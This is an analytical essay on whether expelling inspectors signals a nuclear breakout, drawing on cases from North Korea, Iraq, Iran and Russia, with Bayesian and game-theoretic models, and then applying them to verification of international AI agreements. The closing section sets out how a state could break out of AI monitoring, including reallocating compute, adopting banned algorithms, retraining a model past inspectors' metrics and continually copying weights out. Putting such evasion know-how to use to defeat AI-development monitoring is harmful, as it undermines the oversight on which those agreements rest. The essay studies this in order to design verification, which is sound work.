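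The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States gave notice in August 2022 that it wanted to resume them, Russia used a clause meant for temporary exemptions to close all its sites (Korda 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data about its forces but promised to respect the treaty's limits, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

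In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. It could therefore have broken the treaty by adding two warheads to a single missile. The US government judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year and that any excess in earlier months was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

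Two years later the American assessment was similar. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses "high confidence" that Russia did not greatly exceed the treaty's limits in 2024. The department could not certify that Russia had complied, because Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. But the department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security.

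American officials could be more confident of detecting a large increase than a small one because they still had national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to those on submarines. This would probably involve work at many bases, which satellites would have a fair chance of detecting. A few extra warheads on one missile would be much harder to detect. Inspectors might have missed them too, since they could count the warheads on only about ten missiles a year, but Russia would have run some risk of being caught.

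The State Department handled the gap in its knowledge better than the intelligence agencies had over Iraq. It reported what it believed separately from what it could no longer confirm, and it did not treat Russia's refusal as proof of cheating. This was easier with Russia because years of inspections and data exchanges had provided a recent baseline. The department also had less reason for alarm, since a few extra Russian warheads would hardly change the military balance, while a first Iraqi bomb would have changed a great deal. The treaty expired in February 2026, so neither country is now under a legal limit.

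### Iran's first cut, in 2006

Iran had already cut inspectors' access once, in 2006, before it began to remove monitoring in 2021. That January it broke the seals on enrichment equipment it had agreed not to use and prepared to resume research. On 4 February the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Two days later Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, which it had been following voluntarily, and told the agency to remove all extra cameras and seals by mid-February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) records that Iran began feeding uranium gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February.

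The timing suggests retaliation, as it did in 2022. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants, and the agency kept its cameras on the enrichment work at Natanz and accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared. The following year, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, according to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* reported that they had only moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007.

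On this evidence, the 2006 cut was a false alarm, but Iran was secretly building the Fordow enrichment plant around that time. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* uses commercial images to date the start of construction to between January 2006 and June 2007. Iran said construction began in the second half of 2007. The IAEA had images of work at the site in 2002 and 2004 and of steady construction from 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

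The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in September 2009. Inspectors went there a month later and found room for up to 3,000 centrifuges but no nuclear material, according to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*. A state would need a hidden enrichment plant for a sneak-out, but Fordow did not prove that Iran had resumed work on a bomb.

When Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, it also ended short-notice visits. These might have helped inspectors find Fordow, although inspectors would first have needed a reason to suspect the site. Nobody outside Iran knows whether its leaders had the plant in mind when they cut access. No breakout at Natanz followed, but the cut may have been an unrecognised warning of a sneak-out.

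### Programmes that inspectors did not see

Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 is the best-known example of the opposite failure. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium elsewhere. By 1990 the scientists had built four centrifuges with foreign help. That November, American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. Inspectors uncovered the enrichment work only after Iraq lost a war and had to admit them to far more places.

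Iran hid its enrichment work for even longer, and inspectors had access to its declared sites the whole time. It decided to pursue centrifuges in 1985, received an offer of parts and designs from a smuggling network in 1987, and acquired components for 500 machines in the mid-1990s. According to the IAEA, Iran's "policy of concealment" lasted until October 2003, 18 years after the decision.

The same network, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, supplied Libya with centrifuges and a bomb design. Libya was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but its programme became public only when it gave up the weapons work in December 2003. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Inspectors had been visiting Syria's small research reactor near Damascus, but Syria had never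 declared the desert site.

North Korea very likely belongs with these countries, because it seems to have developed centrifuges while inspectors were living at Nyongbyon. These governments had little reason to expel inspectors who were looking at the wrong buildings.

### The cases side by side

The table counts work towards a nuclear weapon if it was under way when access ended or began within about two years. For Russia, it counts only a large breach of the warhead limit. Iran's cuts to access from 2021 to 2023 appear as one case because they were part of the same dispute.

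| | Prohibited work under way | No such work known |
|---|---|---|
| **Access ended** | North Korea 2002; North Korea 2009 | Iraq 1998; Iran 2006 (disputed); Iran 2021–23; Russia 2022–23 |
| **Inspectors still had access** | Iraq before 1991; Iran 1985–2003; Libya until 2003; Syria until 2007; North Korea's enrichment before 2002 (probable) | Most other states under safeguards |

The two North Korean expulsions are easy to classify because the country reprocessed fuel within months of each. Iraq is the most certain false alarm because investigators searched the country afterwards. Russia's classification depends on satellites and other intelligence. Iran's cuts to access in 2021–23 are a clear false alarm only for its declared plants.

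Iran in 2006 could go in either column. If Fordow counts as prohibited work, then such work accompanied three of the six cuts in access instead of two. Iran's suspension of cooperation in July 2025 is not in the table, because the inspectors had already left under attack and nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to its uranium since. North Korea's confrontation with the IAEA in 1993 and 1994 is also missing, because inspectors kept some access and the deal with the United States froze the plants before anyone could see what North Korea would otherwise have done.

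The state had ended access in only two of the seven cases of prohibited work in the left-hand column. A government that relied on expulsions for warning would have missed the other five. Expulsion may be an even less reliable signal than that, because the column omits secret programmes that nobody found.

### Why the table cannot give a probability

Six cuts in access by four countries are too few to support a percentage. Moving just Iran's 2006 case to the other column would raise the share with prohibited work from a third to a half. The table also leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons but had no comparable access to end, because they never accepted inspections of all their nuclear material.

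States usually end access during a crisis, which makes the cases harder to interpret. Sanctions, a censure or the threat of war may lead a government to shut out inspectors, and the same pressure may make it want a bomb. To tell whether the loss of access is a warning beyond the crisis itself, one would have to compare these cases with equally serious crises in which inspectors kept their access. The states in the bottom right of the table do not provide that comparison, because most were not in a crisis.

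Other governments' responses may also have affected whether a weapon followed. Iraq was under sanctions throughout its four years without inspections, and the damage to its economy helped weaken its pool of nuclear scientists. Without that pressure, Saddam Hussein might have acted on his wish to rebuild the programme. Some apparent false alarms could therefore have been correct warnings of a breakout that outside pressure prevented, and they cannot be identified from the outcome alone.

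### What an expulsion should do to an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. What matters is how much more often the evidence appears when a suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10 per cent of serious nuclear crises involve a breakout. Suppose also that states expel inspectors in 60 per cent of breakouts and in 20 per cent of other crises. The probability of a breakout after an expulsion is then

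*(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25 per cent*

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 crises. Ten are breakouts, and the state expels inspectors in six of them. It also expels inspectors in 18 of the 90 crises without a breakout. That makes 24 expulsions, of which six, or one in four, accompany a breakout. An expulsion therefore raises the probability of a breakout from 10 to 25 per cent, but three in four expulsions are still false alarms because crises without a breakout are so much more common.

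The reason inspectors leave also matters. If they leave because another country is about to bomb, they would leave whether or not the host was building a weapon, so the probability stays at 10 per cent. Iraq's refusals to cooperate in August and October 1998 could reasonably have raised suspicion a little, but the withdrawal in December should not have added to it.

After inspectors leave, a lack of evidence is less reassuring than it was before because fewer people can look for it, but it still does not make a secret programme more likely.

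A 25 per cent chance of a breakout is high enough to justify steps that a government can reverse, such as moving satellites, preparing sanctions and pressing for the inspectors' return, but it is a much weaker basis for an invasion.

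## Would a state bent on breakout expel the inspectors first?

How alarming an expulsion is depends on which states have reason to order one. A state racing to build a bomb seems to have less reason than most, because expelling inspectors alerts other governments on the first day, while a secret diversion may go unnoticed for weeks. Iran, Libya and Syria all hid nuclear work while inspectors were visiting other facilities.

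But secrecy only helps a state that can work out of the inspectors' sight. In 2002 North Korea could not have moved its fuel rods out of their pond without the resident inspectors finding out, so it lost little by expelling them. It may also have benefited, because other governments spent months disagreeing about what the expulsion meant.

### A twelve-week dash

Suppose a state needs 12 weeks to produce the material for a bomb and has no secret plant, so it must use one that inspectors visit. If it starts quietly, the inspectors discover after two weeks that material is missing. This evidence is strong, so rival governments need only one more week to decide what to do. If the state instead expels the inspectors on the first day, its rivals know immediately that something is wrong, but they argue for eight weeks because some think it is bluffing and others want to send an envoy.

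| | Secret diversion | Open expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until rivals find out | 2 | 0 |
| Weeks they take to decide | 1 | 8 |
| Weeks left to act | 9 | 4 |

The expulsion gives the rivals five fewer weeks to act, even though the warning comes two weeks sooner. If they need six weeks to stop the dash, they can stop a secret diversion but not an open expulsion. They can stop either if they need only three weeks, and neither if they need ten.

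In this example, expulsion is better for the state whenever the argument would last more than three weeks. Eight weeks is realistic, since the IAEA Board took almost nine weeks just to refer North Korea's case to the Security Council after the country announced its restart in 2002.

Inspectors may also miss a secret diversion. Suppose the rivals need six weeks to act and the inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching the diversion in time. Secrecy works one time in five. An expulsion works if the rivals argue for more than six weeks, so it is the better choice if the state thinks the chance of that is above 20 per cent. If visits were rarer and the chance of detection were only 30 per cent, secrecy would work 70 per cent of the time, and expulsion would be better only if the state put the chance of such a long argument above 70 per cent. Good inspections therefore make a breakout more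 likely to begin with an expulsion.

A patient state might do better still by expelling the inspectors during a quarrel over sanctions and then doing nothing suspicious for several months. Its rivals might conclude that it was only bargaining, and no inspectors would be there to notice when the breakout began.

### Expelling inspectors to strike a bargain

The rivals in the example disagree because states also end inspectors' access for reasons unrelated to breakout. One is to get something in return for restoring it. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state can extract the most from Washington when it has a moderate amount of nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb it has not yet built. If it has too little, its threat to build a bomb isn't credible, and if it has too much, it can no longer convince anyone that it will hold back.

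Volpe developed the argument in the 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, using the cases of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. According to New Books Network's summary, the limits of this sweet spot correspond to the ability to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In an interview with the NPS Foundation, Volpe compared the relationship between latency and leverage to an upside-down U.

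Expelling inspectors makes a state's threat of breakout more believable, but it also makes its promise of restraint harder to believe. A state that wants only to bargain should therefore choose steps it can reverse. In 2021, for example, Iran would have had less to offer if it had destroyed its camera recordings instead of keeping them under seal.

In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) question whether a state gains any bargaining power by hiding whether it has armed. In their model, a powerful government faces a weaker one that may or may not strongly want nuclear weapons. The powerful government can attack, do nothing or offer a payment in return for verified disarmament. Benson and Wen compare a version in which the powerful government can see whether the weaker one has armed with a version in which it cannot.

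They find that the weaker government can get no more through uncertainty than it could with inspectors present. The stronger government may even pay more under inspections, because it is less likely to waste its money. If this is right, a state seeking concessions should threaten to expel the inspectors but let them stay. Iran avoided a censure in much this way in September 2021.

A state may also build while it bargains. The political scientists Bas and Coe find that governments are most likely to reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal relies on the threat of immediate conflict, while an early one relies on sanctions. But a late deal must also be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. If such a state expelled inspectors, it would be both bargaining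 and making real progress towards a bomb, and it might not decide whether to finish until it saw the offer.

Volpe finds the most leverage in the middle of the range, which is where Bas and Coe find deals least likely. This difference may come partly from their using different scales. A state that has just learned to make bomb material is about halfway along Volpe's scale, but a worried rival may think it is close to success.

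### Keeping an enemy guessing

A state may also shut inspectors out to hide weakness. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. One of his commanders called this policy "deterrence by doubt".

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled the idea. A small power can pay to develop an advanced weapon, though the attempt may fail. A big power cannot see the result unless the small power admits inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. The big power's leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack an unarmed state; a hawk, who would attack whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, who would attack only if it is unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces,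 and the big power does not know whether the small power's leader is normal or "crazy", meaning more likely to do something dangerous such as sharing the weapon with terrorists.

If others always find out whether a state is armed, even a normal leader tries to get the weapon, since an opportunist would attack a state known to be unarmed. If nobody inspects, doubt gives even an unarmed state some protection, so a normal leader will sometimes do without the weapon if it is expensive enough. Armed and unarmed leaders both refuse inspections in this situation. The unarmed leader wants to preserve the doubt, while the armed one fears that revealing the weapon would make him look like the crazy type. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the state is armed.

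A small example shows how much doubt is needed. Suppose an opportunist would gain 3 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 7 by attacking an armed one. If the chance that the state is armed is *p*, the average result of an attack is

*3 × (1 − p) − 7 × p = 3 − 10p*

This is negative only if *p* is above 30 per cent. A bluff therefore works only if a good many of the states that refuse inspections really are armed. The example leaves out the danger of letting an armed state keep its weapon. Including that danger would make an attack more tempting.

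Baliga and Sjöström find a second stable outcome, in which armed states admit inspectors to display their weapons and only unarmed states refuse, so a refusal proves that the state has no weapons. This is hard to imagine among non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a state that displayed a bomb would be admitting that it had violated the treaty.

Their most surprising result is that the big power itself may gain from the doubt. If weapons are so expensive that doubt leads many small powers not to build them, every type of big-power leader is better off without inspections. If weapons are cheap, small powers are likely to build them anyway, and some opportunists would rather know. Doubt can also harm the small power, because the more aggressive opportunists attack despite it, and some of them attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had known.

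Benson and Wen are less favourable to ambiguity. In their model, deterrence by doubt is the best outcome for both sides only under limited conditions, and inspections are usually more likely to lead to peace without new weapons. They also point out that if doubt protected a state completely, the state would have no reason to pay for a bomb, and once its enemies realised this, they would stop suspecting that it had one.

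Neither model fits a breakout well, because both concern a state that may already have the weapon, and a state in breakout does not have it yet. If inspectors saw last week that its uranium was still in gas form, its enemies need not fear nuclear retaliation and have a reason to strike before that changes. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that a state partway through a weapons programme may be vulnerable to attack, but leave that problem for later work. Deterring enemies by keeping them unsure whether it had a bomb was thus a more plausible motive for North Korea in 2002, when the CIA thought it might already have one or two, than it would be for a state known to be a year away from its first.

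### Fear of what inspectors might pass on

A state that isn't cheating may still want to hide information that would help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, two states bargain repeatedly. One can pay to arm itself, with some chance of success in each round. The other can make it an offer or take costly action against it, which may mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The first state chooses whether to be open to monitoring. Openness makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal information that would help the other side in a war.

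If openness carried no military risk, the two states could always agree on a level of monitoring that made a deal work, however tempting it was to cheat. If there is a risk, inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. Sometimes no deal is possible because no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The balance can also shift after a deal is in place. A visit that was harmless in peacetime becomes dangerous when an attack is likely, as Iran has argued about its bombed sites since 2025.

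Coe and Vaynman's best example is Iraq in the 1990s. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites such as Saddam's palaces and the facilities of his Special Security Office, which was in charge of both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested he might also be worried about his own security.

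The same model covers a state that intends to cheat. It can arm in secret while inspections continue, or shut the inspectors out first. Shutting them out brings immediate punishment, whereas secret work might go unnoticed for a while, but it also denies a rival the advantage that inspections would give it in an attack. If that advantage isn't worth exploiting, the cheating state gains nothing by shutting the inspectors out. In this model, then, a cheating state ends access only where an innocent state would also have reason to fear inspections.

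Coe and Vaynman assume that a rival recognises the closure and can respond immediately, so their model leaves out delays like the eight weeks of argument in the earlier example. Such a delay would give the cheat a second reason to expel inspectors. The delay would also depend on innocent states' fears, because those fears make it reasonable for the rivals to disagree.

### Attacking on suspicion

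Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when a government would start a war to stop another from becoming stronger. They focus on investment in weapons, which others can try to deter. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of an attack is enough to deter it, and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, a state is tempted to finish its weapon in secret, before others can stop it. Its adversaries know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

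According to Coe and Vaynman, Debs and Monteiro also argue that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost after the 2003 invasion, despite an insurgency. But the group could go anywhere because Saddam had already fallen. While he was in power, inspections that thorough might have helped his enemies remove him.

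A simple comparison gives a first idea of how much suspicion is enough for an attack. If *p* is the probability that a breakout is under way, *L* is the loss if it succeeds and *C* is the cost of an attack that would certainly stop it, attacking pays on average when

*p > C / L*

If an attack would do a government 40 per cent as much harm as the rival's bomb, the government has to be at least 40 per cent sure of a breakout to justify attacking. The 25 per cent probability from the earlier illustration would not be enough. If the attack would do only a tenth as much harm, 25 per cent would be more than enough. An attack with only an even chance of stopping the bomb would double these thresholds, to 80 and 20 per cent. Two governments with the same intelligence can therefore reach opposite decisions because one is more afraid of the bomb or has less to fear from retaliation.

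The comparison leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which a government usually has. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme that advances partly by chance and a rival that has imperfect information about it. Without a deal, the rival waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Much depends on luck, including when the programme makes progress and when the rival learns of it. The state may therefore build a bomb before the rival expects it, or the rival may start a "mistaken" war against a programme that was less advanced than it seemed.

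Inspectors make it easier for a rival to hold off attacking. Suppose a known weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance each month of reaching its final stage, and a rival will attack once it thinks the programme is more likely than not to have done so. If inspectors visit every month and find no progress, the rival's estimate never rises above 10 per cent. Without inspectors, it reaches 47 per cent after six months and 52 per cent after seven, even if the rival has learned nothing new. The rival then attacks, though there is a 48 per cent chance that the programme has not reached its final stage.

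This calculation applies only if the rival knows, rather than merely suspects, that the programme is running. But a state that continues its programme as a bargaining chip runs the same risk as one determined to build a bomb. By expelling the inspectors, it gives up its best means of showing that it has not gone further.

Bas and Coe find, however, that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. One possible reason is that a government that expects warning puts off acting and sometimes waits too long.

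### When only a cheat would expel inspectors

In game theory, an action is "separating" if only one type of player would take it and "pooling" if both types would. Real cases fall in between. The earlier illustration, in which an expulsion raised the probability of a breakout from 10 to 25 per cent, assumed that states expel inspectors in 60 per cent of breakouts and 20 per cent of other crises. If they did so in only 2 per cent of other crises, the probability would rise to 77 per cent. If they did so in 60 per cent, an expulsion would carry no information and the probability would stay at 10 per cent.

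Expulsion best distinguishes a state seeking a bomb from an innocent one when an innocent state would lose a lot and gain little by it. A country that imports its reactor fuel, faces no sanctions and has no enemy threatening to bomb it would have almost nothing to gain by expelling inspectors. If it did so anyway, other governments should be very worried. A country under sanctions and threat of attack might expel inspectors to bargain for sanctions relief or to protect itself, whether or not it wanted a bomb.

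Cheats also tend to stop sending a clear signal once everyone understands it. Suppose only cheats expelled inspectors and rival governments knew this. After an expulsion, those governments would need perhaps one week to decide instead of eight. In the 12-week example, they would have 11 weeks to act, compared with nine after a secret diversion, so the cheat would do better to keep the diversion secret. A state that has a choice will therefore begin its breakout with an expulsion mainly when innocent states expel inspectors too. The exception is a state that inspectors would catch on the first day anyway, since secrecy would gain it no time.

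Even when an innocent state and a state bent on breakout would both expel inspectors, the way they do it may help tell them apart. A state bent on breakout can easily copy an innocent state's complaints about spies and offers to negotiate, but it cannot leave the material it needs under watch. Leaving that material under watch is therefore good evidence that a state is not using it to break out, although the state may have a secret plant elsewhere. Moving the material out of sight is weaker evidence of breakout, because a state that fears an attack might do the same.

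By this test, Iran's cut to monitoring in February 2021 looked less like a breakout than North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in December 2002. Iran left its enriched uranium under inspection. North Korea unsealed its fuel pond and reprocessing plant, even though restarting its reactor alone would have put pressure on Washington.

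## How long would a breakout in AI take once observers had left?

Published estimates of how long a breakout in AI would take range from less than a day to about a year. They differ mainly because of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A state that had spent years installing chips would be much closer to a breakout on the day it expelled foreign observers, just as Iran's growing uranium stock cut its breakout time from a year to about a week.

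### Who would be watching

No foreign inspector appears to work today in a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, but only to brief staff and discuss cooperation, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still treats mutual verification as something to explore. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

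Private evaluators have gone further. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of the company's own risk assessors. A Chinese inspector would be harder to admit, because the redactions were meant to keep such details from rivals.

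In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* set out whole-lab inspection, the most direct proposal for foreign observers. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Much of this monitoring already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes.

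The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a broader scheme called Plan A in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China would move almost all their AI chips into data centres open to each other's auditors and raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the plan, estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Simpler checks could begin sooner. Inspectors with access could count chips and install cameras in data centres now, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

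The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a much stricter regime in a draft agreement published in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow smaller runs if they were declared and monitored.

### The steps of a breakout

A breakout in AI would be an open or quickly visible dash to a capability that an agreement prohibits, using data centres that others already know about. The capability might be a model above an agreed limit, or AI systems that do AI research on their own.

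The state could begin by taking chips away from customers. AI companies use the same chips to answer customers' requests and to develop better models, so they can move chips from one use to the other without building anything. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown with a company that uses 20 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 51 per cent to serve customers. Without the slowdown, it would use 66 per cent to make models more capable. Going from 20 to 66 per cent would give its researchers 3.3 times as much compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as some models assume, they would work about 1.8 times as fast.

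Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error in such figures to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to mislead them. A shift of this size would therefore be obvious while the auditors were there. After they left, outsiders might have to infer it from slower service or new limits on customers' use.

The state could also start using prohibited algorithms. Under Plan A, companies may study new training methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that a defector could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. A bomb programme has no close equivalent, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not shorten the weeks or months that the centrifuges need to do it.

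Training takes longer, but perhaps not very long. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then

*10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days*

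Ten times as many chips would finish in three days if they could all work together efficiently. The calculation covers one successful run but not the experiments before it, which may take much longer.

A breakout might not need a large new training run. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on practice tasks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss, a common measure of progress in the first stage, does not depend on the second. A state could therefore take a permitted model and train it further in programming or research without changing the measure inspectors had relied on.

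Finally, the state would copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A copy in another building works as well as the original. Plan A tries to prevent copying with data connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and with searches of people leaving the building. But those precautions work only while somebody enforces them. Davidson expects a careful defector to copy the weights out continually from the start, so that an attack on the data centres would not destroy its progress.

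### Chips and uranium

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors can check a state's declarations by measuring the material itself. But a chip used to train a prohibited model looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can count the chips, but they need logs or monitoring equipment to know what the chips were used for.

Wohlstetter's worry about legal stockpiles therefore also applies to AI. The stockpile would be the data centres, which would be in legitimate use until the breakout began.

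On the other hand, a secret AI programme may be much slower than an open dash. Large data centres are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces, and a handful of companies make nearly all the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a state using only the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do AI research.

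Most of the secret nuclear programmes described earlier relied on buildings that inspectors never visited. If the estimate for hidden chips is right, a state that wanted to win an AI race would have to use the data centres that observers were watching. It would have the same reason to expel the observers that North Korea had to expel inspectors in 2002, when its plutonium was in a pond beside the inspectors' quarters.

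The estimate assumes that Plan A also slows algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms have recently become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs all of a country's chips today would need only 1.5 per cent of them in about two years and four months.

### A lead that shrinks during a pause

Gan has built the most detailed model of how much time would be available. In it, a leading country and a follower agree to pause AI development, and the follower secretly resumes. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion slows as the gap between them narrows, because the follower has less left to learn.

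In the simplest version, the follower catches up after

*T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)*

months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is how much faster the follower initially advances by diffusion than by its own research. Suppose diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as research. The follower then needs ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months. Before the pause it was only six months behind. It needs twice that time because it can no longer learn from new work by the leader, and it has to finish the last stretch mostly by itself.

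The leader can respond by restarting its own programme. It stays ahead if

*time to detect + time to respond < the follower's catch-up time*

as long as the pause is not due to end sooner anyway. This is the earlier formula for timely warning, with deciding and acting combined.

The catch-up time shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement for years. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts from the same capability but with more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret advance, they would no longer discover it in time after the first year of the pause.

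Gan models only secret advances, but the condition can also be applied to an open expulsion. If the follower expels the observers on the day it starts its advance, and the leader understands why, the time to detect falls to zero. The table gives the months left, using illustrative figures of three months for detection and four for a response.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Left after a secret advance | Left after an open expulsion |
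|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 | −1.26 | 1.74 |

The expulsion changes the outcome only in the last row, where the response comes in time instead of more than a month late. The margin is thin enough that eight weeks of argument about what the expulsion meant, as in the earlier example of a twelve-week dash, would use it up.

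Gan also asks how long both countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. By the formula for deterrence given earlier, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of catching it (0.7/(0.7 + 1.5)). Keeping the same chance within a shorter period takes more work and costs more.

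In this example, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and the cost then reaches the most that either country would pay. After that, both would rather race than keep paying. Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would make cooperation end earlier, in month 10.9.

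Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a weak standard for safety, because a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time.

The leader might also break out, and the follower would then need time to respond. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the model but assumes that 12 months would be available for this response. If that period also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for a decisive lead, cooperation would last only until month 12.4.

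A breakout would take less time between closer rivals. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader, and did not depend on diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were level, a secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once, and the breakout time would depend on how large a lead has to be before it matters. Plan A would move the United States and China towards this position. Davidson points out that China would nearly catch up in compute under the plan, and that publishing every new algorithm would remove much of the American lead in research.

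### From a year to a day

Davidson's estimate of the speed of a breakout is more alarming than Gan's, partly because the two estimates have different endpoints. Gan estimates how soon a follower could match an existing model, while Davidson estimates how soon a state could get from the level at which a pause held AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Under Plan A, governments restrain software from about 2030 but let compute grow. By Davidson's reading of the plan, total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would then be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 625 times as fast in 2040, which Davidson rounds to 600. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two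 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

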